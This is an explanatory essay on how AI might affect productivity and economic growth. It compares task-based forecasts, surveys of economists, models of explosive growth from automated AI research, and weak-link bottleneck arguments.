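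He also calls the 5% "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, and expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years. Dividing a TFP gain of 0.7% by the labour share gives a GDP gain of only 1.2%. GDP can rise by more because automation moves work from people to machines, which requires more investment than normally follows a rise in TFP.

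Korinek and colleagues published the most detailed new set of inputs in September 2026, in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They offer three scenarios covering 2024 to the start of 2030, without assigning probabilities. The annual rates in the last row are calculations from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where readers can try their own inputs.

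| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

In the extreme scenario, TFP growth would average about 3% a year, three times its recent rate, and nearly all of the increase comes from the task formula. Economists get a modest lift from the same formula because of the numbers they put into it. If AI is expected to do 30% of the economy's work by 2030, at less than half the cost, the formula implies a jump in TFP growth.

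The same paper's figures can be used to estimate AI's effect on TFP so far. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from data for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14% of the economy's tasks and did about 10% of the work in them. The first figure comes from records of what people use Anthropic's Claude models for, and the second from Census Bureau surveys of firms. Together they imply that AI was involved in 1.4% of the economy's work. With the gains per use that the three scenarios assume for 2026, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024, compared with the 0.55% to 0.7% that Acemoglu forecasts for an entire decade.

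If that is right, Acemoglu's forecast will probably turn out too low. The argument is weakest on the gain per use, where Korinek and colleagues rely on trials and on results from leading users. Acemoglu replies that most firms using AI see no real gains yet. Productivity statistics can't settle the dispute, because a gain of 0.4% over two years is 0.2 points a year, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

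### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a one-time increase in the level of productivity, so the extra growth ends once every firm has adopted AI. Aghion and Bunel call their 0.68 points transitory for this reason. The Penn Wharton projection shows the same pattern over a longer period. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 points a year in 2032, and over the forty years after 2035 AI adds 2.2% to the level. A new wave of AI could bring further savings, but a forecaster would have to add them as a separate assumption.

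The formula also omits invention. Research enters it as one more task, weighted only by its cost. The United States spends about 3.5% of GDP on research and development, so if AI cut the cost of all research by 40%, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 0.035 × 0.40, or 1.4%.

The idea production function gives a larger gain. The same budget would now pay for 1.67 times as much research. With λ at 1, β at 3 and initial TFP growth of 1% a year, growth would jump to 1.67% and then gradually fall back as ideas became harder to find. TFP would be about 5% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher in the long run. The task formula leaves out most of this gain because it includes the cost of research but not the benefit to everyone who later uses the ideas.

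The example favors AI because it assumes that every part of research, including laboratories and clinical trials, becomes cheaper at once. Even so, the gain averages about half a percentage point a year over the first decade. Adding AI's effect on invention doesn't by itself take growth outside its historical range. Growth would leave that range only if cheaper research led to still cheaper research, or if the savings kept growing.

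Korinek and colleagues include an idea production function and find that it hardly matters by 2030. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than without AI. They assume that research spending stays on its usual path as a share of GDP, so research effort rises only as fast as AI makes the whole economy richer. The gains in ideas then take decades to build up. Their model also leaves out some ways research could improve AI itself, and they say their estimate is likely to be a lower bound.

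The formula also leaves out new and better products, as Cunningham notes of the Penn Wharton projection. Other omissions could make it too optimistic. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out the new firms that usually bring innovation.

### Adding an innovation sector

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, include invention directly in the growth accounts. Their title adapts a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who in 1925 called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn, because breeders could use it to develop a superior corn for each locality. Steam power, by contrast, was useful almost everywhere but did not help people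 invent in this way. Bontadini and colleagues think AI is useful almost everywhere and also helps people invent.

They divide the economy in two. An upstream sector produces commercial knowledge, including software, R&D, designs and marketing. A downstream sector uses that knowledge, along with labour and machines, to make everything else. AI raises TFP upstream, which raises labour productivity across the economy in two ways. First, the upstream gain adds to the total in proportion to the sector's size. If the sector made up 12% of GDP and AI added 3 points a year to its TFP growth, the economy would gain 0.36 points. Second, downstream firms get more and better software and other knowledge to work with, which is a form of capital deepening.

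In this account, AI's effect is large because the upstream sector is large. Knowledge production already accounts for 10% to 15% of GDP in many economies, and software alone for about 4% in some. Steam engines took about a century to reach 4% of British GDP, so for decades even very fast improvement in them did little for the whole economy.

Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI could add as much as 1 point a year to American labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. One point of labour productivity corresponds to about 0.6 points of TFP at the usual conversion, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Unlike theirs, this gain has no built-in end and lasts as long as AI keeps improving the upstream sector faster than other technologies improve the rest of the economy. They base that lead on recent investment trends rather than on research effort and the difficulty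 of finding ideas, so their model can't show whether the lead would shrink or reinforce itself.

They also think AI already shows up in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity grew 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024, up from 0.8% in the previous five years, and they attribute half of the increase to software. But that half covers all software, and for most of those years very little of it involved generative AI. The finding is better evidence that software matters than that AI does, and it is compatible with the view of Carollo and colleagues that the causes of the pickup came earlier.

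### What economists expect

All these estimates come from a few authors. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 academic economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy research, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, according to a summary of the same name by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with the Chicago Fed and several universities.

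Respondents forecast the economy as they expected it to be, and then again under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells.
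- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

The median economist forecast TFP growth of 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for 2050. When told to assume rapid AI progress, with machines that beat people at most things, the median economist forecast 2.0% and 2.5%. The 2030 figure is about the growth rate of the 1950s and 1960s, and the 2050 figure is only slightly higher. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

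An ability counted towards a scenario only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The rapid scenario therefore rules out the concern behind Acemoglu's original 23%, that AI might cost too much to be worth using. Economists who still forecast 2% must have other reasons, such as slow adoption or tasks that remain bottlenecks.

In their written reasons, some respondents pointed to the decades between the spread of earlier technologies and the resulting productivity gains. Others wrote that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, or that people would remain the bottleneck in many industries. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit GDP growth, because none ever has. The most optimistic respondents expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, and one forecaster expected five to ten years' worth of TFP growth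 in a single year. Economists generally agreed that AI was most likely to raise growth a lot by speeding up research, which the task formula leaves out.

Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected different results from the same AI, and less because they expected different AI. Economists and AI experts had similar expectations of the technology, with economists giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61% and AI experts 62%. The economists were much less certain about its economic effects. Assuming rapid progress, their 80% range for GDP growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year.

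Better AI since the survey closed may therefore not have changed many minds. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet regard GDP growth of 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. With the workforce growing 0.5% a year, that implies TFP growth of 2.1% to 2.7%, which is higher than in the best postwar periods but still short of tripling.

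### The forecasters' record

A median forecast near the historical average could reflect what economists know about how economies absorb technology, or they may simply have anchored on the average. Karger and colleagues report that economists cited historical base rates among their reasons. Base rates are usually a good guide, but they are less useful for judging whether something unprecedented is about to happen. No rich country has sustained 10% growth, but people did nearly all the research in those economies, so their record is weaker evidence about an economy where AI does much of it.

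In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, Kishor examined how forecasters coped with the last big change in productivity growth. Since the early 1990s the Philadelphia Fed has asked forecasters, in its Survey of Professional Forecasters, to predict average labour productivity growth over the next ten years. From 1992 to 1998 the median forecast stayed at 1.5%, but growth over the following decade was between 2.1% and 2.7%, depending on the starting year. Forecasters had raised their prediction to 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending, and growth over the next ten years was 1.3%. Their forecast had fallen to 1.3% by 2023, including a cut in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, and was back up to 1.8% by early 2026.

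The 1990s forecasters have a good defence, because the data they had didn't show a boom they could extrapolate. In early 1997 the published figures put productivity growth over the previous ten years at just 0.7% a year, so a forecast of 1.5% was optimistic. Growth in 1996 was first estimated at 0.8%, then revised over the years to 2.7%. But this defence doesn't make their forecasts any more useful for spotting the next boom.

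Kishor's record doesn't show a bias towards pessimism, however, because forecasters underestimated labour productivity growth before the boom and overestimated it afterwards, by as much as 1.2 points each time. An error of that size corresponds to about 0.7 points of TFP growth. If the economists' TFP forecast of 1.2% for 2030 were off by 0.7 points in either direction, growth would be 0.5% or 1.9%, almost exactly the rates in the slowest and fastest stretches since the war. For TFP growth to reach 3%, economists would have to be underestimating labour productivity growth by about 3 points, two and a half times the largest error in the record.

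## The case that automated research makes growth feed on itself

People who expect growth to go well beyond that record argue that the record is too short. Since the late nineteenth century, better technology has made people in rich countries wealthier without leading them to have more children. For thousands of years before that, better technology led to more people, who had more ideas. AI could restore this feedback loop, because a richer society can buy more machine researchers even if its population doesn't grow.

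### The loop that ended around 1880

Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop between ideas and population. A better crop produced more food, the food supported more people, and some of those people thought of further improvements. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone in the larger population could use each one.

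In the idea production function, every advance in technology makes the next one harder. But where food limits the population, an advance also lets the population grow, which adds research effort. Growth accelerates if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty. Population figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) fit this account. The world's population was about 200 million in the year 0 and took 1,100 years to double. The next two doublings took 660 years and 140 years.

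Around 1880, families in industrial countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. From then on, better ideas made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year since about 1900, as Davidson would expect once the loop had broken.

Some of the evidence for the loop comes from regions that had no contact with one another. The economist Michael Kremer compared five such regions and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match among five regions would occur by chance only once in 120 times, but regions that differ in population usually differ in other ways too.

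Other evidence suggests a single jump in growth. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of the loop to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model could readily explain. Most research on very long-run growth treats that period as a one-off change in how economies worked. The estimate that English productivity didn't grow at all before 1600 is also consistent with a one-off change, though medieval wage records are too rough to distinguish zero growth from 0.03% a year. Davidson thinks the loop and the one-off change both mattered. The more the one-off change explains, the less reason there is to think that restoring the loop would make growth accelerate again.

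Another possible explanation for the end of the acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson checked this against several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still risen with output, even with diminishing returns as steep as those observed. If population had not risen with output, growth would have stopped accelerating even if ideas had been much easier to find. He therefore attributes the end of the acceleration mainly to the demographic transition, but allows that he could be wrong.

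### Machine researchers instead of more people

Davidson imagines AI robots that can do any worker's job for less money. Society could then invest part of its output in more workers, as it now does in more machines, and some of those workers would do research, which would restart the loop. He saw a more than one-in-three chance that such robots would cause explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. He did not expect this within twenty years of writing, because the economic statistics of the time showed no sign of it.

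No large economy has grown at anywhere near 30% a year. Davidson replies that growth rates of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were also unprecedented at the time. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30% on principle, but the precedents give only modest support, because the rise from 3% to 30% would be ten times as large in percentage points as the rise from 0.3% to 3%.

Several heads of AI companies hold versions of this view. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He calls today's use of AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (AI designing its own successors). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI could "greatly accelerate economic growth rates" and that it has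 advanced much faster since the summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI".

Moll and Imas collect some of the growth rates suggested by people in the industry. Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% "and beyond". An Anthropic researcher advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the advice. If the workforce grows 0.5% a year and the labour share is stable, Amodei's range implies TFP growth of 5.7% to 8.7% a year.

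These people profit when investors believe them, but their calls to slow the process are harder to explain as salesmanship. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's September essay, according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If governments adopted these limits, growth could fall short of what the technology allows.

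Academic researchers make the case more cautiously. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could soon compress years of AI progress into months, but they say the evidence is preliminary. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

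### When a loop is strong enough to explode

If each improvement leads to a smaller one, a feedback loop fades instead of accelerating growth. In their 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues work out how strong the loops must be for growth to keep speeding up, which they call explosive growth.

Their model covers four activities in which machines can take over tasks: producing goods and services (Y), research on AI software (S), research on chips, or hardware (H), and all other research, which raises TFP (A). Each has an automated share f, the fraction of its tasks that machines do, and each kind of research has its own β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. With α for capital's share of income, so that 1 − α is labour's, growth explodes if:

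f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

To see where this comes from, suppose the machine workforce becomes 1% larger. Its size depends on how many chips there are, how much computing each chip does, and how efficiently the software uses it. The left-hand side of the condition is the further percentage increase that the original 1% eventually causes. If it is below 1, each round of growth is smaller than the one before. If it is above 1, each round is larger. Taking λ as 1, the four terms work as follows:

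- **f_S/β_S:** Machines do a share f_S of software research, so 1% more of them raises research effort there by f_S × 1%. After diminishing returns, software ends up better by f_S/β_S × 1%, and the same chips can run that many more machine workers.
- **f_H/β_H:** The same happens in chip research, where the result is more computing from each chip.
- **f_A/((1−α)β_A):** Other research raises TFP by f_A/β_A × 1%. Once investment has caught up, output has risen by 1/(1−α) times as much, the multiplier of 1.67 from the growth-accounting section. If people keep spending the same share of output on chips, the number of chips rises in proportion.
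- **f_Y:** Machines also produce goods and services. An extra 1% of them raises output by (1−α) × f_Y × 1% at first, and reinvestment multiplies this by 1/(1−α). The two factors cancel, leaving f_Y. Here too, the extra output pays for more chips.

The terms add together because the activities share one machine workforce. For example, better software or better chips would provide more machine workers for research on both.

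Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research, all estimated from how much extra research past progress has required. The table applies these values and a labour share of 0.6 to four cases.

| Activity | Contribution if machines do every task | 13.3% automated everywhere | 17% of software and chip research only | All software research only | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
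| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 1 ÷ (0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Automating about 13% of tasks everywhere is therefore enough to make growth accelerate, as is automating 17% of software and chip research with no automation anywhere else. Automating all of software research and nothing else only just reaches the threshold, so software would improve at a steady rate.

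Chip research matters most because progress there has become harder only slowly. But the β of 0.2 for chips may make the feedback look stronger than it is. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that human thinking makes up only 60% of what goes into hardware research. If machines could replace only that part, the chip contribution would fall from 5 to 3 and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 18%. They also note that experts warn current chip technology is approaching physical limits. With a β of 1 for chips, the threshold would be 28%.

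Even 28% seems low, and 13% is somewhat suspect. Engineers have long used computers to lay out and test chips, and better chips have run better design tools. On these figures, chip research would explode by itself if machines did a little over 20% of it. Yet the industry has needed more and more researchers just to maintain its pace of progress. Design tools may have mostly helped engineers with their tasks instead of taking them over. Or the tasks left to people may limit chip research more than the condition allows, since it assumes that a great deal of machine work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks needn't prevent an explosion, provided automation advances fast enough.

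It is hard to say how close AI research is to the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If the same share applied to all AI software research, it would contribute 0.26 to the total, and automating another 15% of chip research would supply the rest. But a company's count of completed work differs from the model's f, which should weight each task by its importance to the result.

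In a research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guess at the odds that each feedback loop would accelerate without help, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. They give software about a 50% chance, chip technology about 65%, and a third loop, in which AI and robots build the chip factories, 80%. They give the three loops together a 90% chance. Software has the lowest odds but could move fastest, because better programs can be installed without building factories.

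### A simulation that reaches infinity

The condition shows whether growth accelerates but not how soon. To gauge the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and simulated growth became infinite within six years.

The last column of the table shows why so little automation outside software matters so much. Fully automating software research brings the total to 1, and 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, including 0.25 from chip research. But the result depends heavily on the β for software. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, software would contribute only 0.67, the total would be 0.99, and growth would not explode.

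Output becomes infinite in a finite time if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If output doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. A real economy would reach some physical limit long before then. The model produces an infinite value because nothing in its equations stops growth from accelerating, so it can't show what would stop it or how large the economy would be at that point.

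Davidson made a similar reply to critics in 2021. He argued that all economic models apply only within some range, and can be informative up to the point where they break down. He added that in some models of AI, growth rises without limit but never becomes infinite, so the case for acceleration doesn't depend on infinite growth. Chan and colleagues are more worried about the range, because economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, not the double-digit rates that an explosion would bring. Some research problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

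Past extrapolations are another reason for caution. The curve Roodman fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 2047, but actual growth since 1960 has been slower than his model predicts. The model assumes that population rises with output, which had stopped being true in rich countries decades earlier. An electricity shortage, a law, or something else equally ordinary could interrupt the new loop.

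The simulation also assumes full automation of software research from the start, so its six-year figure is not a forecast that growth will explode by 2032. It implies that if software research were fully automated and the β values held, growth would accelerate over years rather than generations.

### How fast software could improve by itself

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast software would improve if AI did all AI research and the stock of chips stayed the same. The research group Forethought considers the same scenario in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and points out that manufacturing would not slow software progress.

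If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to software quality A. If we substitute A for R in the idea production function, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). Software progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. After a first doubling at that pace, the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be 512 times as good as at the start and improving more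 than ten times as fast.

The calculation leaves out an immediate jump that automation might bring. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models. With that many, the first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months.

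Other parts of the case are less secure. Davidson and colleagues use almost the same β for software, but full automation of software research only just reaches the threshold in their model because they use a different λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which is surprising given that researchers often duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1, progress would stay at roughly its present pace.

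Chan and colleagues note that the estimates could be too favorable. AI companies were rapidly adding computing power during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that extra computing power. The estimates could also be too low, because they mostly ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. Acceleration requires a ratio of λ to β above 1. The 90% ranges for this ratio in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a ratio of 1 or less.

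The calculation also leaves little time for training new models towards the end. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while training a leading model can now take three months or more. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead, or find ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how far that would go. Because the calculation ignores limits, it also implies that software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. The tenfold speed-up comes less than two months before that point, so its exact date is not very reliable. The evidence still makes rapid acceleration a serious possibility if AI takes over all of AI research.

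### From better AI to faster TFP growth

In this calculation, A stands for the quality of AI software, not TFP. Software could improve 512-fold while productivity in hospitals, farms and building firms hardly changed. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic who worked on both Davidson's 2026 model and Chan's paper, separates how capable AI becomes, how fast it spreads, and how much it raises productivity in each sector that uses it (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). He told NPR that if AI "can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it won't affect the economy (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

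Automated research would matter most for TFP in fields outside AI. Suppose that software improves 512-fold, that this provides 512 times as many machine researchers, and that they do 5% of the research tasks in those fields. By the reasoning behind the explosion condition, effective research effort would rise by a factor of 512^0.05, or 1.37. TFP growth of 1% a year would become 1.37%. For growth to triple, machines would have to do about 18% of the tasks. Even then, growth would fall back as ideas became harder to find, unless the machine workforce kept growing.

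That calculation assumes research outside AI can use the extra workers as soon as they exist. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might not speed up technology much even if it is far better than people at most things, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve new products. An AI can test a change to its own code within hours, but biologists may have to wait for cells to grow.

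Some models of very capable AI show large gains without explosive growth. RAND, an American research institute, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can fully replace human workers. In its simulations, full replacement added 2.6 percentage points to annual GDP growth at the median and 3.8 on average, so a minority of runs with much faster growth pulled up the average. RAND describes these figures as an upper bound on the gains. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15% a year. *What will our economic future look like?* explains that this would probably take both self-improving AI and quick adoption in office work. Even so, most of the gain that Korinek and colleagues calculate for 2030 comes from using the resulting AI for ordinary work, not from new ideas.

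How much the economy gains also depends on what people buy. One reviewer of Davidson's 2021 report, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, argued that if productivity doubles every year for one product and stays the same for another, overall growth will eventually fall to zero. As the first product becomes cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the second.

The effect of the 512-fold improvement also depends heavily on whether extra machine work can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose that machines do 5% of the work that people now do in producing goods and services. With a labour share of 0.6, those tasks account for 3% of costs. If machine work can make up for other work, as the explosion condition assumes, 512 times as much of it multiplies output by 512^0.03, an increase of about 21%, before any new investment. If it can't do so at all, the economy can at most save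 the 3% it was spending on those tasks, which raises output by about 3%.

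## The case for slow acceleration, held back by tasks that stay hard

Many growth economists think that plenty of one kind of work mostly can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a house needs wiring as well as a design, and having more free designs doesn't get the wiring done. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a "weak link" because it limits total output, just as a chain's weakest link limits its strength.

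People who stress weak links may still think growth could speed up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. But in the published version of the essay, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

### Why unlimited output of one task adds so little

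The argument starts from a production function that combines the output of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. With two tasks at 10 units each, total output is 5. Ten times as much of the first task raises the total to 9.1, and an infinite amount raises it only to 10, because 1/Y₁ can't fall below zero. At any σ below 1, the other tasks keep total output finite however much the economy has of one task.

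*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. In a competitive economy, a task's share of costs, s, equals its term's share of the sum. If software output became unlimited, its term would vanish, leaving 1 − s of the sum and multiplying total output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With s at 0.02 and σ at 0.5, that factor is 1/0.98, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2%.

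This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so the programmers whose work is now free don't move to other tasks. If they and their equipment did move and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s), and the gain would be 4% instead of 2%. The table shows both versions for software and for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP.

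| σ | Unlimited software, nothing else changes | Unlimited software, freed resources move | Unlimited cognitive work, nothing else changes | Unlimited cognitive work, freed resources move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

The software result holds up well, since the gain stays in single figures throughout, but the result for cognitive work doesn't. Even at a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, letting people change jobs raises the gain from 19% to 78%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. This is an extreme case, because it assumes unlimited cognitive work within a decade and office workers who soon become as good at building and nursing as the people already doing those jobs. But it shows that weak links alone rule out a large jump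 in growth only when a small part of the economy is automated.

### Weak links inside a research project

Aghion and colleagues found that weak links in producing goods and services can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything, and that weak links in research can prevent explosive growth.

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of that work, puts numbers on the second case in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The paper treats a research project as a set of tasks and calculates how much faster it would go, for the same budget, if machines became much better at some of them. About two thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries pays for people, and the rest pays for equipment, materials and buildings. If everything in the remaining third became infinitely productive, with σ at 0.5 and the laboratory free to spend the savings on researchers,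 progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building. If it could do only half of the work that equipment and materials now do, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

Larger gains require AI to take over tasks from researchers. The next table gives the upper limit on the speed of progress when machines are infinitely good at the tasks they do.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of progress, as a multiple of today's |
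| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration is therefore impossible until AI has taken over a little more than half of researchers' tasks. Past that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive the machines need to be. At 60% they would have to be roughly 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80% only about 10 times. This is why Benjamin Jones cares more about how many research tasks AI can do than about how well it does any of them. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experiment.

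These multiples describe the initial speed of progress, before the remaining ideas get harder to find. They also apply to one field at a time, but the economy has to combine fast fields with slow ones. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". A tenfold acceleration in software design wouldn't bring a tenfold acceleration in TFP growth if construction methods improved no faster than before.

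His choice of σ rests partly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a σ of about 0.5 in the typical field. But that study compared teams made up of different people, and how a strong researcher compensates for a weak colleague may be a poor guide to how AI compensates for a missing laboratory. He also argues from experience that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. Telescopes and microscopes exceed human senses by similarly huge factors. Each of these tools does only one step of a project, so they are less informative about a machine that could do most of the steps.

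### What automation did for growth after 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much weak links have mattered so far. In their model, a machine or a person can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth consists of people getting better at individual tasks plus any productivity growth unrelated to tasks. Machines add the rest because they improve faster than people, but only on the tasks they already do.

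The term for automation itself is zero. A firm replaces a worker when a machine has just become equally cheap, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later because the machine keeps improving, whereas the worker would not have. How much growth we attribute to automation therefore depends on whether we count these later improvements.

To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens. Each task had to be one that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle. The tool then estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55%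 in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing each year.

TFP grew 1.2% a year over the period. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti find that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With an average capital share of 0.35, the machines' contribution is 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, which accounts for all the growth. A baseline near zero is less surprising given that the official figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices, without a computer, than a graduate of 1950.

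They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the same pace. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that people spent almost nothing on them. Capital's share of income, which was 42% in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, and better machines would have stopped adding much to growth. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. In the industries they study separately, the lost share is 28% in agriculture since 1950 and, since 1987, 20% in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

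If this is right, the economy needs a steady supply of newly automated tasks to keep growing at its usual rate. Some of the automation from AI will then only maintain that rate, as tractors, machine tools and earlier software once did, rather than raise it.

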